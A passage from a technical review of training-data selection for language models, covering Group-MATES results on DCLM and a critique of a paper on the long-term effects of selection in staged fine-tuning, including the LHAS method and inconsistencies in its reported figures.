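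To select data, Group-MATES divides the pool into 10,000 clusters of examples with similar representations. Within each cluster, it repeatedly adds the example with the best predicted effect, given those already chosen. The test benchmark was DCLM, whose pool had already been extensively filtered. Its core score is the average accuracy on 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing.

| Selection method | 412M parameters | 1.4B parameters |
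|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| Educational-quality classifier | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| MATES | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Group-MATES | 0.235 | 0.307 |

Group-MATES improved on random selection by 10.1% for the smaller model and 4.2% for the larger one. Its advantage over MATES fell from 5.6% to 1.3%. The classifier that did well in *DATE-LM* was slightly worse than random selection for the larger model, perhaps because earlier filtering had already removed most of the text it would reject. The best method therefore depends partly on how clean the pool is.

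Selecting the smaller model's training data by individual predictions alone, without interactions, lowered its core score from 0.235 to 0.227. Interactions therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement over random selection. Nearly 90% of the drop came from the five symbolic problem-solving tasks. On those tasks, the larger model scored almost the same with Group-MATES as with MATES, so the benefit of modelling interactions may not carry over to larger models.

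Group-MATES also captures only part of what joint selection could achieve. In a test of 100 updates, choosing data by its measured joint effect nearly doubled the improvement from selection, while the fitted model performed about 6% better than individual scores. The model was good at identifying examples that made each other redundant, but poor at identifying those that strongly reinforced each other. Because Group-MATES measures each pair over two updates, it can also miss interactions that take longer to appear.

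### Long-term costs of immediate gains

Developers often fine-tune a model in stages, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, then code. Examples chosen for one stage also change the starting point for the next. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain how this can cause harm. Let $\bar g_S$ be the average gradient of the selected examples, $g_{\text{next}}$ the gradient of the next task's loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate. To first order, one update on the selection lowers the next task's loss by $\eta\, g_{\text{next}}^\top \bar g_S$. A one-step score uses the gradient of the current held-out loss, so it does not prevent this quantity from being negative, in which case the next task's loss rises.

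For instance, suppose the current held-out gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the next task's gradient is $(1, -1)$. Two examples with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a dot product of 1 with the current held-out gradient. Their dot products with the next task's gradient are 1 and $-1$, so training on the first will also help with the next task, but training on the second will make it harder.

The argument is sound, but it is unclear whether the paper's results come from training real language models. The paper describes fine-tuning an "8B-class open LLM" without naming the model, and lists only "candidate datasets". It attributes its main results to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" and refers to what "the intended implementation" does. These phrases would fit a simulation, so the results are best read as an illustration of the argument.

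| Selection method | Current task | Early learning on next task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Gradient size or similarity | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| Usefulness and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 |
| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

Higher is better in every column except forgetting, which measures how far performance on earlier tasks has fallen. Choosing data by gradients gave the best result on the current task but the slowest learning on the next one and the most forgetting. None of the methods uses a plain one-step score, though the gradient method is related to one.

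At least one set of figures in Yang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent. They define a "myopia gap" as the difference between a method's rank on the current task and its long-term rank, divided by the number of methods minus one. With seven methods, LHAS ranks fourth on the current task and first over the long term, so its gap should be 0.5, but the paper reports 0.10. A method that selects for quality ranks fifth on both, so its gap should be zero, but the paper reports 0.36.

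Yang and colleagues propose Long-Horizon Aware Selection (LHAS) as a remedy. It starts with a score for immediate usefulness and diversity, then adds credit for covering skills that earlier selections missed and for gradients that suit a small sample of possible future tasks. It also subtracts a penalty for repeatedly choosing the same kind of example. In the table, LHAS scores one point lower than the gradient method on the current task but has the best results on the other two measures. However, only LHAS uses a sample of future tasks, which gives it an advantage. The comparison does not separate the benefit of that sample from the benefit of the other additions.

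Following each example's effect through more updates would not solve the problem of later stages. When Deng and colleagues varied the number of updates, only two worked best for a language model. Even an accurate longer forecast would measure the effect on the current held-out data, so it could not identify examples that make a different task harder to learn.
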